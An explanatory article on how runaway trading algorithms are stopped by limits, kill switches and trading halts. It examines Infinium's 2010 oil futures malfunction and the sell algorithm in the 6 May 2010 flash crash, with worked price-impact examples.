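# Stopping a Runaway Trading Algorithm: Human Override, Kill Switches and the Price Distortion They Are Meant to Prevent

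## How an automated trading system places orders and how it can be stopped

Algorithmic trading is the buying and selling of shares, futures and other financial instruments by computer program. A trading algorithm decides on or sends orders without a person approving each one. Some trading algorithms look for profitable trades themselves; others carry out, piece by piece, a purchase or sale that a fund manager has already chosen. They have become the normal way to trade: ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the European Union's securities markets authority, calls professional trading without them an exception. (ESMA draws the line more widely. It also counts programs whose orders a trader must authorise, so long as the program sets the price, the timing or the quantity.)

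A runaway algorithm keeps sending orders its operator does not want. The operator ends up with a large position in shares or contracts that nobody at the firm chose, and everyone else trades at prices distorted by the unwanted orders. Traders call the event a flash crash when the price mostly returns to its earlier level within minutes. Since 2010, there have been runaway algorithms in the markets for oil futures, American shares and Chinese shares. Firms, brokers and exchanges respond with limits, trading halts and kill switches. A kill switch blocks new orders and cancels waiting ones for an algorithm, a trading desk or a whole firm. How well each of these controls works depends on where it sits in the path of an order and what information it receives there.

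### From strategy to exchange

Most exchanges keep a limit order book for each instrument, a list of every outstanding offer to buy or sell it. Buy orders (bids) are ranked from the highest price down, and sell orders (asks) from the lowest price up. The gap between the best bid and the best ask is the spread, and the quantity waiting at each price is the depth. A trader can add to the book with a limit order, which waits to trade at a set price, or take from it with a market order, which trades immediately at the best prices on the other side. *A Deterministic Limit Order Book Simulator with Hawkes-Driven Order Flow* (2025) uses the usual matching rule, in which the best price trades first and, at equal prices, the oldest order trades first. A limit order may therefore never trade, as *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025) points out, and its owner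 can withdraw it while it waits. Traders call waiting orders resting or working orders.

A market order for more shares than are offered at the best price buys all of those shares, then fills the rest at the next best prices. This is the simplest case of price impact, the price change that an order causes. To limit it, institutions usually have a program split a large order, called the parent order, into smaller child orders and space them out. *The "double" square-root law* (Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues, 2025) used Tokyo Stock Exchange records from 2012 to 2018 that identify the trader behind every order. Parent orders of up to about 1 percent of a day's volume were typically split into about ten child orders, with average gaps of 25 to 150 seconds between them. The child orders have to be small because the quantity at the best price in the most liquid Tokyo shares is only about one ten-thousandth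 of a day's volume.

Suppose a fund's strategy program generates an order to buy 10,000 shares. An execution program splits this parent order into smaller child orders and times them. Software called an order router picks an exchange for each child order and sends it to a broker, whose systems check it against the customer's limits and forward it to the exchange. The exchange runs its own checks before its matching engine pairs the order with those already waiting. Confirmation of each fill (completed trade) then returns through the same systems. Large trading firms often connect directly to the exchange, in which case the broker responsible for them must set its limits using the exchange's tools.

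### A loop and its exits

Stripped to its core, an execution program is a loop:

```
bought = 0
while bought < target and position < limit and not stop_received:
    send("buy 200 shares")
    filled   = read_confirmations()
    bought   = bought + filled
    position = position + filled
```

The loop ends only when it has bought enough, when the firm's holding reaches the position limit (the largest holding that a strategy, desk or firm may have), or when a stop signal arrives. No step in the loop checks the price.

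If confirmations stop arriving while orders still reach the exchange, `filled` is zero on every pass, so neither `bought` nor `position` rises. This one fault keeps both the check on `bought` and the position limit from stopping the program, though they are nominally separate safeguards. If a programmer instead leaves out the line that updates `bought`, only the first check fails, and the position limit still works. The stop signal can work in either case, but only if somebody sends it and the fault has not also cut its path to the program.

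The program can avoid this error by counting orders when it sends them. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), published by FIA, the futures industry's trade association, recommends that a position check add working orders to the holding, so that no later fill can breach the limit. ESMA expects firms to compare the running total of child orders with the parent order, to avoid "possible loops of the executing algorithm". In the code above, this would be a counter, `sent`, that goes up by 200 with every order and ends the loop at the target. The counter doesn't depend on messages from outside the program. If some orders fail to arrive, the program will stop too early, but the firm can buy the missing shares later, which costs less than buying too many.

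### Half a cent a second

In a hypothetical example, a share costs $50.00 and sellers offer 100 shares at each cent above that. A faulty program buys 200 shares a second and sellers add 150, so the order book loses 50 shares a second. That is half the shares at one price level, so the price rises by half a cent a second.

| Time since the fault | Shares bought | Price rise, straight line | Price | Loss if the price then returns to 50.00 | Price rise, square-root curve |
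|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 1,000 | 2.5 cents | 50.025 | 12.50 dollars | 9 cents |
| 1 minute | 12,000 | 30 cents | 50.30 | 1,800 dollars | 30 cents |
| 15 minutes | 180,000 | 4.50 dollars | 54.50 | 405,000 dollars | 1.16 dollars |
| 45 minutes | 540,000 | 13.50 dollars | 63.50 | 3,645,000 dollars | 2.01 dollars |

The loss grows with the square of the time, because the program keeps buying shares at ever higher prices. After five seconds, the loss is still less than the price of a lunch. The last row uses 45 minutes because that is how long the order router of Knight Capital, an American trading firm, ran out of control in August 2012.

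The straight line is a simplification because it assumes that 100 shares are on offer at every cent, however high the price climbs. In practice, higher prices attract sellers. Someone who would not sell a share at 50 dollars may sell at 54. Maitrier and colleagues describe a market in which the quantity on offer, including what people would sell but have not yet posted, grows in proportion to the distance from the current price. If Γx shares are available at a distance x, a buyer who pushes the price up by x has bought Γx²/2 shares in total. A purchase of Q shares therefore moves the price by √(2Q/Γ), so buying four times as many shares moves the price only twice as far.

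Measurements agree with the square root well. Researchers usually write it as

I = Y × σ × √(Q/V)

where I is the price impact of a parent order of Q shares, V the day's volume, σ the day's volatility (how widely the price ranges) and Y a constant near one. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, went through every trading account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years. Across 2,299 stock records the exponent on Q averaged 0.489, or 0.500 once they had corrected a small bias in the estimate; a straight line would have an exponent of 1. For Apple shares Vasaikar (2026), in *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact*, also arrived at 0.50, with a confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.66. That is weaker evidence, since Vasaikar had to guess from anonymous trades which child orders belonged together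 and then fitted the curve through averages for only four size groups, but it too rules out the straight line.

The last column of the table applies such a curve to the faulty program, with the constant chosen so that both versions agree at one minute. After 45 minutes the rise is 2 dollars instead of 13.50. This lower figure may not hold for a runaway program, because the law describes the average effect of traders who were trying to stay unnoticed, and Maitrier and colleagues apply it only when the trader's share of total volume is not too large. A program that sends orders every second without a pause is well outside those data. Sellers also respond to it. In the Tokyo records, liquidity providers (traders who keep limit orders in the book for others to trade against) tended to ask a higher price after each sale, and the warier ones raised it by more than 2 percent of the day's volatility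 after the first. If the sellers in the example grew wary and put back 50 shares a second instead of 150, the price would climb three times as fast.

A runaway program may have no reason to buy, but its mistaken purchases move the price as much, on average, as well-informed ones, because orders reach the market anonymously. Economists have often attributed price impact to the chance that the buyer knows something. Maitrier and colleagues tested this explanation by shuffling traders' identities at random and assembling artificial parent orders from unrelated trades. The artificial orders had the same square-root impact as real ones.

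### Where an order can be stopped

A pre-trade control is an automatic check that an order must pass before it reaches the exchange. Common controls limit the size or value of a single order, how far its price can be from the market price, the number of messages per second, and the number of times a strategy may trade and re-enter by itself. ESMA divides these checks into hard and soft blocks. A hard block rejects the order, and ESMA does not accept a check as a hard block if anyone on the trading desk can override it, whether by changing the setting or by splitting the order into smaller ones. A soft block is a warning at a lower threshold, which the trader may dismiss, preferably only after typing in the order's details again.

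Traders, brokers and exchanges can each apply the same check, such as a cap on order size, for different reasons. A trader sets the cap according to how much risk the firm will accept, a broker sets it to hold a customer to an agreed limit, and an exchange sets it to keep out orders too large for its market to absorb. An operator further along the order's path sees orders from more traders but knows less about what each trader intended.

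| Layer | Who operates it | Information it works from | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy limit | The trader, within settings agreed with risk staff | The program's own record of orders and fills | Fills missing from that record; orders from other programs |
| Firm's kill switch | The trader or the person responsible for risk | Alerts and order flow from one system or the whole firm | Orders that do not pass through the systems it controls |
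| Broker's limits and kill switch | The broker | One customer's orders through that broker | The same customer's orders through other brokers |
| Cancellation on disconnection | The exchange, automatically | Whether a trading session is still connected | Unwanted orders over a healthy connection |
| Trading halt | The exchange | Prices and orders from everyone in its own market | Faults that move the price too slowly to trigger it |

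Many firms run their checks on an internal server, so that an order that fails a check cannot leave the firm. The British regulator, the FCA, found this arrangement when it examined ten trading firms for its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). All ten had adequate pre-trade controls, but some had no document that made clear who owned them, which matters a good deal when somebody has to change a control quickly.

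Brokers need a way to reach a customer's orders that does not depend on the customer. FIA's *Order Handling Risk Management Recommendations for Executing Brokers* (2012) asked for a separate tool that lets a broker view and cancel orders even after losing control of its trading platform, and also for a kill switch. The exchange can host the kill switch. According to CME Group's *Kill Switch* guide for risk administrators, the executing firm, the clearing firm that guarantees its trades, or the exchange can activate the switch on the futures exchanges of CME Group in Chicago, and the message rejecting each later order identifies which of them did. FIA adds that a customer must not be able to reverse a kill switch that its broker has activated.

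Cancellation on disconnection is meant for a program that has stopped working and left orders in the book, rather than one that keeps trading out of control. When the exchange detects that a session has gone silent, it tries to cancel that session's resting orders, but not those from the firm's other sessions. FIA reports that a customer who trades through a broker's systems usually gets no such protection when its link to the broker fails, and has to contact the broker to have the orders cancelled by hand.

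A trading halt, or circuit breaker, is the least targeted of these tools because it pauses trading for everyone in a security or a market, usually after a large price move. The pause gives people time to find the fault, but the faulty program is still running when trading resumes unless someone has switched it off.

### Three things that "stop" can mean

A firm that wants to stop an algorithm may want to block new orders, cancel resting orders, or sell off the position the algorithm has built. A kill switch does only the first two.

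Blocking new orders stops the program from adding to its position with further orders. In the 50-dollar example, this freezes the position because the program uses market orders and leaves nothing in the book. If a program buys with limit orders, its resting bids can still fill after the block whenever another trader sells into them, until somebody cancels them. Cboe Futures Exchange has separate settings for blocking new orders and cancelling open ones, `blockNewOrders` and `cancelOpenOrders`, according to FX News Group's *Cboe Futures Exchange to provide “Kill Switch” functionality via Secure Web API*. The settings do not carry over to the next trading day, so a firm that has not found its fault overnight has to set the block again.

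Cancellation can also be incomplete. According to CME Group's *Kill Switch* documentation, the switch does not cancel mass quotes, which are bundles of prices submitted together by a market maker (a firm that continuously offers to buy and to sell). It also does not cancel resting orders while the market is closed or in the last 30 seconds before it opens. Some firms would rather not have everything cancelled, because a trader who holds a large position may be relying on a resting order to reduce it. FIA wants cancellation on disconnection to remain optional because it can add to the risk in that situation.

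Selling off the position is slower and costs more. After 15 minutes the firm in the example holds 180,000 shares, bought at an average price of 52.25 dollars. If other traders have since pushed the price back to 50.00 dollars, the firm has lost 405,000 dollars before selling any shares, and its own sales will push the price lower. Selling more slowly reduces that impact but leaves the firm exposed to further price changes for longer.

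A kill switch can even prevent a firm from reducing its position. CME's switch blocks everything from the affected customer except the messages that keep the connection open, so the firm cannot sell through the sessions it has just shut. FIA mentions a less restrictive design that accepts orders that reduce risk and rejects those that increase it. This design needs a correct figure for the firm's position, but that figure is often wrong when an algorithm runs away.

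### Too slow and too blind

Vasaikar counts an average of 3.2 million order-book events a day in Nasdaq's data feed for Apple shares. Over a session of six and a half hours, that is about 137 a second for one stock on one exchange. A person takes roughly a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, and about 34 events occur in that time.

Before stopping a program, an operator has to notice that something is odd, rule out a legitimate trade or an unusual market, find out which program is responsible and decide that stopping it will do more good than harm. All this takes much longer than the physical reaction. FIA describes using the kill switch as a judgement to make as a last resort, when other measures have failed or are not feasible. If the process takes one minute, the program in the example has bought 12,000 shares. If it takes 15 minutes of telephone calls, the program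 has bought 180,000. With a human in the loop, a person would have to approve each 200-share order, or one every second, which is too fast for any real review. The remaining option is a human on the loop, who watches and can intervene. ESMA expects two such watchers, the trader in charge and a risk function that does not answer to the trader, and the head of the trader's own desk does not qualify as the second.

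Automatic limits are fast enough, but each one tests a single quantity, and a runaway program can look normal by that measure. For example, a program that sends one order for 200 shares every second never triggers a cap of 1,000 shares per order or a limit on messages. Its orders also pass a rule that they must stay within 2 percent of the current price, because that price rises with the program's purchases. A circuit breaker at 5 percent, a size that FIA gives as an example, pauses the market after eight minutes and 20 seconds, when the firm already holds 100,000 shares. Limits that add up orders stop the program sooner. A position limit of 10,000 shares ends the run after 50 seconds, and a limit of 20 repeated executions ends it after 20 seconds, with 4,000 shares bought and the price up by ten cents. Under FIA's version of the repeated-execution limit, the strategy then stays off until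 a person with authority turns it on again.

Both checks depend on a correct count, and lost confirmations are not the only source of error. Nasdaq offers member firms an automatic kill switch that adds up the value of their trades and, where applicable, their open orders, then cuts them off above a limit they choose. It leaves out orders routed on to other exchanges. If a router spreads a faulty order evenly over four exchanges, each records a quarter of the buying, so a limit that each applies to its own total takes four times as long to trip as it would if all the buying were on one exchange. One remedy is the drop copy, a near real-time report of a firm's orders and fills that the exchange produces separately from the ordinary confirmations. A firm can compare it with its own records to find missing fills while there are still few of them.

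The industry disagrees on how much a kill switch adds to other controls. FIA argues that the switch may be redundant where trader, broker and exchange all run adequate pre-trade controls. Michael Chin, interviewed a week after the Knight failure for Flanagan's (2012) *Taming Runaway Algos in the Wake of Knight*, wanted both the monitoring and the switch to sit outside the trading system, so that a cascading fault could not disable them too. Neither is neutral, since Chin ran a company that sold such switches and FIA represents firms that would be subject to them. FIA's argument also depends on the controls being adequate. In the 50-dollar example, a 10,000-share position limit that relies on the faulty program's own confirmations will still show a position of zero after 45 minutes, and only someone checking a different record will have a reason to use the switch.

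## Infinium's oil futures algorithm, February 2010

On 3 February 2010, Infinium Capital Management, a Chicago firm that traded with its own money, lost control of a program that was buying oil futures. The firm's limits on the size of each order and on how much a strategy could buy both failed, as did a safeguard meant to halt trading when trades came in too fast. Within half a minute, Infinium owned about $355 million worth of oil futures that it had not meant to buy.

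The program traded two products whose prices follow crude oil. One was the crude futures contract of the New York Mercantile Exchange (NYMEX), an agreement to buy or sell 1,000 barrels at a fixed price for delivery in a given month. The other, according to International Business Times' *High-frequency firm fined for trading malfunctions*, was the United States Oil Fund, an exchange-traded fund (ETF), whose shares trade on the stock market like a company's. When one product's price moves first, a program can try to trade the other before its price catches up.

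### Three seconds of orders

The most reliable account is the *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2011) from CME Group, which owns NYMEX. The notice sets out the findings of a NYMEX disciplinary panel. Infinium settled without admitting or denying the violations. The program malfunctioned at about 1:26:28 p.m. Chicago time and sent 6,767 limit orders in roughly three seconds, each to buy one contract for March delivery. By 1:26:52, Infinium had bought 4,612 contracts at prices between $76.67 and $77.45 a barrel. The other 2,155 orders were canceled.

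Each contract covered 1,000 barrels, so the firm had bought 4.6 million barrels, for between $353.6 million and $357.2 million. If every order had traded, the total would have been about $520 million.

The panel did not report who or what stopped the orders. Reuters, which broke the story in August 2010, had seen letters from Infinium's lawyer and notes by one of its developers. *Infinium Capital´s odyssey into HFT Oil ETF/Oil Futures arbitrage* (ASusilovic, 2010), a post on a traders' forum, copies the main passages. According to the developer, the flood of orders "choked" the firm's order router, which was "dead in the water" a few seconds after the start. The algorithm was off after five seconds. If this is right, the router's capacity was the first thing that limited the orders, and a faster router would have let more through.

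Some of the limit orders may have rested in the order book, so the last purchases could have come up to 20 seconds after the program sent its last order. Infinium then sold the position within minutes, mostly through large block trades, and lost $1.03 million, or about 22 cents a barrel. During the selling, an employee entered orders under a colleague's user ID, which the panel added to the firm's violations.

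### The effect on the oil price

Reuters' *Runaway algo shows new rules needed* (2010) attributed a one-dollar price surge to the algorithm. The panel's figures support a slightly smaller move, since Infinium's purchase prices spanned 78 cents, or about 1 percent. The panel gave no market price from just before the first order or just after the last, so the full move may have been larger, and other traders' orders may explain part of it.

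Even 78 cents is a lot for a purchase of this size. On the next day, which was unusually busy, traders exchanged more than 496 million barrels' worth of the same contract, according to International Business Times' *Oil plunges 5 percent, biggest drop since July*. Infinium's purchase was less than 1 percent of that. With its constant set at one, the square-root law of price impact predicts a 1 percent move from such a small share of volume only if the day's volatility is more than 10 percent. If only half as much oil traded on 3 February, volatility would still have to be about 7.5 percent. A runaway program probably moves the price more than the law predicts.

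Much of the rise seems to have disappeared quickly. NYMEX set the settlement price, its official closing price, less than four minutes after the malfunction began. CNNMoney (2010) reported a settlement of 76.98 dollars, 47 cents below Infinium's most expensive purchase and down 25 cents from the day before.

The claim that Infinium also caused the two-day fall of about 5 dollars that followed is much weaker. Reuters suggested only that the glitch "may have been a catalyst", in a report that Cayman Compass reprinted as *Oil trading mayhem investigation*. Scott O'Malia, a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, went further and told Reuters that "prices plunged as a result". Chilton (2010), another commissioner, was more careful, and in *Statement on High-Speed and Algorithmic Trading* he referred even to the one-dollar spike only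 as something that news articles had reported.

The panel's findings do not cover the fall in oil prices on 4 February, when the contract settled at 73.14 dollars, down 3.84. Journalists that day pointed to a stronger dollar, the debts of Greece, Portugal and Spain, and rising unemployment claims in the United States, while several traders suspected that a hedge fund was selling a large position. They did not know about Infinium, so their failure to mention it is only weak evidence that it was not involved. But according to Reuters, Infinium had sold its oil within minutes on 3 February, so it had none left to sell the next day.

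### Limits set for the wrong product

Two of Infinium's automatic limits could shut down a strategy. One tripped if the strategy sent an order above a maximum size. The other, which the firm called "maximum shutdown units", tripped if the strategy bought or sold more than a set number of contracts in one product.

The cap on order size could not stop the algorithm because every order was for a single contract, the smallest quantity possible. Infinium may have chosen that size out of caution. *How Do Proprietary Trading Firms Control the Risks of High Speed Trading?* (Clark and Ranjan, 2012), based on interviews with nine firms of Infinium's kind for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports that such firms typically try a new strategy in the live market with small quantities first.

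Infinium had designed the strategy to trade the ETF against crude, but somebody mistakenly configured it to trade crude against the ETF. The shutdown limit on contracts failed because it still had the values meant for the ETF, so the program bought crude with no working limit.

The panel did not publish the limit, but a made-up figure shows how large the error could be. Suppose the limit was 10,000 units and a share of the fund cost 40 dollars. The limit would then cap a position in the fund at 400,000 dollars. A crude contract was worth about 77,000 dollars, so the same limit would allow a crude position of about 770 million dollars, and all 6,767 orders would fit under it. The panel's wording would also fit a limit that counted only the fund's shares, in which case the count would have stayed at zero however much crude the program bought.

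A position limit can fail even when every confirmation arrives and the count is correct, if the system compares that count with a limit chosen for another product. One way to avoid this is to set limits in dollars, since $355 million is alarming in either product. All but one of the firms that Clark and Ranjan interviewed restricted the dollar value that each account could trade. Another way is to store the limit for crude with the product itself, outside the strategy's settings, so that swapping the products in one file cannot also swap their limits. The FIA Principal Traders Group's *Recommendations for Risk Controls for Trading Firms* (2010), published nine months after the malfunction, called for size limits that firms can configure by product and for risk limits in "multiple independent pre-trade components" of a trading system.

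Infinium's third safeguard did measure a suitable quantity. It was supposed to shut down trading if the firm received ten or more fills in a second. On 3 February the firm averaged about 190 fills a second over the 24 seconds, but the safeguard did not shut down trading, and the panel did not explain why.

If it had worked, the result would have depended on how it counted fills. A system that trips at the tenth fill could have acted within milliseconds, while one that adds up fills at the end of each second would have let the first 2,250 orders out before it reacted. A cap on outgoing messages, which the Principal Traders Group also recommended, does not have to wait for fills. One firm interviewed by Clark and Ranjan had an algorithm that was not logging confirmations, so it kept sending sell orders until a separate risk system detected the problem within seconds and shut it down. The firm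 then adopted a similar measure, changing the algorithm to track how many orders it sent per second.

But more checks take more time, and these firms compete on speed. To reduce delays, most of the nine applied fewer pre-trade checks to some strategies.

### An hour or two of testing

Infinium's three-phase testing procedure for new algorithms included trading in a simulated market and six to eight weeks of back-testing, in which a firm runs a strategy on past market data. The oil algorithm got one to two hours of back-testing. It malfunctioned on its first day of trading in the real market, and its final version dated from the night before.

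More back-testing might not have caught the fault, because a test on past data can use a different configuration file from the live system. Testing in the simulated market was more likely to reveal it, because the strategy would have had to send orders there and someone could have noticed that it was buying the wrong product. Infinium's haste was not unusual, as a few of the firms that Clark and Ranjan interviewed adapted code from existing strategies and put it into live trading within minutes. Similar faults have since cost other firms money. CME fined Aardvark Trading 205,000 dollars for the "improper configuration and modification" of a system that disturbed prices in interest-rate futures, and for failing to test the code properly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Automated Trading Firm Fined for Computer Problems* (2016).

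Infinium had less excuse than most firms, because it had lost control of another program twice in the previous four months. CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2011) describes these earlier malfunctions, which involved Nasdaq 100 futures. On 28 October 2009, the program entered an order to sell 136 contracts, then repeatedly raised the quantity and lowered the price to the best bid, so that each change led to immediate sales. The order grew to 1,086 contracts in about four seconds. The program entered some 55 more sell orders and changed 21 of them in the same way. Between 8:08:32 and 8:08:39 a.m. it sold 6,958 contracts, at prices from 1716.00 down to 1687.75, a drop of 1.6 percent. Infinium asked the exchange to apply its policy on mistaken trades, and the exchange adjusted the prices of only the 763 contracts that had traded below 1691.50.

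The same program had malfunctioned in a similar way on 7 October. Infinium then told its traders verbally to disable the faulty function until a planned software overhaul. It did nothing else to fix the function or turn it off, and the function was running again three weeks later. A spoken instruction is weaker than even a soft block because a trader who forgets it sees no warning on screen.

The exchange's panels fined Infinium 500,000 dollars for the October malfunctions, which involved a fault the firm already knew about, and 350,000 dollars for the oil malfunction. Greg Eickbush, Infinium's chief operating officer, told Reuters that the fine was probably the largest in this market for a human error without fraud. The two fines together were less than the loss on the oil trades.

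In setting the fines, the panels gave Infinium credit for new controls consistent with the practices of the Principal Traders Group, an industry body to which it belonged. Infinium's chief executive, Charles Whitman, also sat on the small committee behind the CFTC's *Recommended Practices for Trading Firms, Clearing Firms and Exchanges* (2011), which recommended that every trading firm have quantity limits, price limits, caps on executions and messages, and a kill button. Infinium thus helped shape its industry's standards, but they were not lax on this point, since a working cap on messages would have stopped the oil program almost immediately. Binding American rules on automated futures trading came later.

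### The case against the trader

The exchange also disciplined the trader, Neil Brookes. According to CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2011) on Brookes, he was "live-testing" a strategy he had developed, and an error in its configuration file set off the orders. He had relied on the shutdown at ten fills a second, which had worked many times before. The panel accepted that he was not responsible for creating, maintaining or supervising that system. It still fined him $50,000 and suspended him from trading on CME's exchanges for 25 business days, because he was responsible for entering the trades. He neither admitted nor denied the violation.

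This comes close to strict liability, under which people answer for harm they cause whether or not they were careless. The rule the panel applied forbids acts detrimental to the exchange, and its text does not require intent or negligence. CME has a separate rule for firms, which Mondaq's *Risk Desk Editor Examines Strict Liability Rules of the CME* summarises as making a firm liable for its agents' misdeeds. Strict liability is easier to defend for a firm than for Brookes, who had no control over the safety system that failed him, because a firm can enforce its testing procedure, maintain its safety systems and keep an unfinished strategy out of the market.

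Brookes did have some control over whether to run the strategy that day. It was new, it had skipped most of the firm's testing, and he was counting on an emergency shutdown to protect the market from its mistakes. Choosing to run it under those conditions is a better reason to penalise him than the fact that he entered the trades. How much blame he deserves depends on questions the panel left open, such as whether a supervisor had approved the live test and whether he could see which limits applied to his strategy. If the firm routinely let its developers skip the procedure, most of the fault lies with the people who ran the firm.

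Whitman, however, blamed "human error in a software test group" and said those involved had left the firm, in a statement to the Financial Times quoted in Finextra's *HFT firm's faulty algo blamed for oil price surge*. The panel's findings do not support blaming only them, since it held that Infinium had failed to supervise, test and control its own system. Yet only Brookes was found to have committed an act detrimental to the exchange in the oil case, although the exchange had made that finding against the firm for the October malfunctions. Penalizing Brookes for going live too early seems fair, but the failed shutdown should have counted against Infinium alone.

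Penalties imposed after the fact have limited effect. Yadav (2020) argues that automated trading firms can easily create risks far larger than they could pay for, which undermines the rules that make them liable for negligence and mistakes. The argument is stronger for an employee. Brookes' fine was about one seven-thousandth of the value of the oil futures his program bought, and he could hardly have covered even the million dollars that Infinium lost on them.

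## The sell algorithm in the flash crash of 6 May 2010

Three months after Infinium's malfunction, an algorithm with no known fault helped to set off a much bigger price swing. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell 5 to 6 percent in under five minutes, then recovered most of the loss in the next quarter of an hour. Throughout the fall and for part of the recovery, the algorithm was selling stock index futures for a fund manager, following instructions that did not take price into account.

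Staff of the CFTC and of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, gave the official account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini futures, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and is worth $50 times the index, or about $55,000 that day. A trader who has sold E-minis gains when shares fall, so the sale would offset part of any loss on the company's $75 billion portfolio. The staff did not name the company, but the press widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

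The company used an execution algorithm that aimed to sell 9 percent of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". In simplified form:

```
while sold < 75000:
    volume = contracts_traded_in_last_minute()
    sold   = sold + sell(0.09 * volume)
```

An algorithm of this kind sells faster when trading volume is higher, because a busy market should have more buyers. This reasoning fails if volume is high for some other reason. Over the previous three days, an average of about 5,900 E-minis traded per minute. At that pace, the algorithm would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and taken two hours and 20 minutes to complete the order, but it finished in about 20 minutes.

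### From 2:32 to 3:08

Investors were already worried about Greek debt and the British election, and by 2:00 p.m. the Dow Jones index of American shares was down 161 points, about 1.5 percent, SEC chairman Schapiro (2010) told the Senate. Volatility was high and there were fewer orders in the book than usual.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade very often and rarely hold a position for long, were among the first to buy from the algorithm. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) used confidential records that show which account made each E-mini trade. They counted 16 high-frequency accounts, which together rarely held more than 4,000 contracts. Another 179 accounts, which they classed as market makers, together held at most about 2,000. The two groups could therefore hold about 6,000 contracts, or 8 percent of the algorithm's order, before they had to sell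 as well.

| New York time, p.m. | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The algorithm starts selling |
| 2:32 to 2:42 | High-frequency traders buy about 3,000 contracts; the price slips |
| 2:42 | A steep fall begins |
| 2:45:28 | The E-mini is 5.1 percent below its 2:32 price; the exchange pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price soon starts to rise |
| 2:49 | Shares of Accenture, a consulting firm, trade at one cent |
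| About 2:51 | The algorithm finishes |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its earlier level |

After about ten minutes, some high-frequency traders began to sell aggressively, to bids already in the book. Many of the contracts went to other high-frequency traders, who sold them again. Kirilenko and colleagues call this the "hot potato" effect. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, the 16 high-frequency accounts traded more than 27,000 contracts, 49 percent of all volume, while their combined holding changed by only about 200 contracts.

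Fewer investors were buying to hold than the trading volume suggested. From 2:32 until prices reached their low, accounts that ended the day mainly as sellers sold a net 83,599 contracts, while those that ended it mainly as buyers bought a net 49,665. Other traders bought most of the rest at falling prices. By 2:45:28, the order book held bids for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. The algorithm had been selling that many every 25 seconds on average.

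Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, spread the fall to shares. They bought cheap E-minis and sold either SPY, an ETF that tracks the same index, or shares of the companies in that index. Lower share prices then triggered stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once a price drops to a set level. Where ordinary bids had run out, these sales could reach stub quotes, the placeholder prices that market makers post far from the market without expecting to trade. Accenture's shares fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, then returned to $39.51 a minute later. Apple's shares, which had cost about $250, traded at nearly $100,000, though the exchange later annulled those trades, according to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60 percent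 away from their 2:40 levels. Some of these shares were still falling after the E-mini had begun to recover.

### Volume that feeds on itself

The algorithm's own sales were part of the volume it followed, and so was every resale of the same contracts. Let B be the number of contracts that others would trade in a minute anyway, V the total volume of the last minute, and k the number of times that each contract the algorithm sells changes hands within the next minute, counting the algorithm's own sale. The next minute's volume is then

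B + 0.09 × k × V

This formula is an illustration, not the model behind the official account, and the values of k below are guesses.

If B is 6,000 and k is 5, the algorithm sells 540 contracts in the first minute, which adds 2,700 to the volume and brings it to 8,700. It then sells 783, and volume rises to 9,915. Each increase is smaller than the one before, and volume settles at B/(1 − 0.09k), which is about 1.8 times B. It settles at ten times B when k is 10 and at a hundred times B when k is 11. With k above 11.1, volume would keep growing until the algorithm ran out of contracts to sell.

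| k | Volume after 13 minutes | Volume settles at | Time to sell 75,000 contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 × B | 1.1 × B | 127 minutes |
| 5 | 1.8 × B | 1.8 × B | 77 minutes |
| 10 | 7.7 × B | 10 × B | 22 minutes |
| 11 | 13 × B | 100 × B | 17 minutes |
| 12 | 24 × B | No limit | 14 minutes |

The 9 percent setting is the same in every row. The speed of the sale changes with how other traders respond to it, which nobody at the fund company controlled.

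The real order took about as long as the one in the k = 10 row, but k may have been much lower, because other sellers were also adding to the volume that afternoon. Kirilenko and colleagues put the extra trading at about 14 times the size of the order, but not all of it should be attributed to the algorithm. *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (2012) estimates a related number, the branching ratio, from actual E-mini price changes, including those of 6 May. The branching ratio is roughly the number of further price changes that each price change sets off. In the illustration, 0.09k has the same role, and a disturbance no longer dies out when the value reaches 1.

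Because the algorithm based its sales on the previous minute's volume, its share of current trading fell below its 9 percent target when volume was rising. CME Group (2010), whose exchange runs the E-mini market, pointed out that the fund company accounted for less than 5 percent of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline. If the algorithm was keeping to its rule, 9 percent of one minute's volume was less than 5 percent of the next minute's, so volume was growing by more than 80 percent a minute.

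### Five seconds without trading

At 2:45:28 a safeguard called stop logic paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. CME had built it to interrupt a cascade of falling prices, and it needed no human decision. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not match them. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose by 6.4 percent over 23 minutes.

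The pause did not stop the algorithm, which had sold about 35,000 contracts and had 40,000 left. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports that the regulators' preliminary findings described a firm that only sold, from 2:32 to 2:51. If this was the fund company, it sold more than 7,000 contracts a minute after the pause, nearly three times its average pace during the fall, and the price rose anyway. So the speed of the selling alone cannot explain the price. The buying had also changed. During the recovery, the accounts that ended the day as buyers bought a net 110,369 contracts, almost exactly what the sellers sold.

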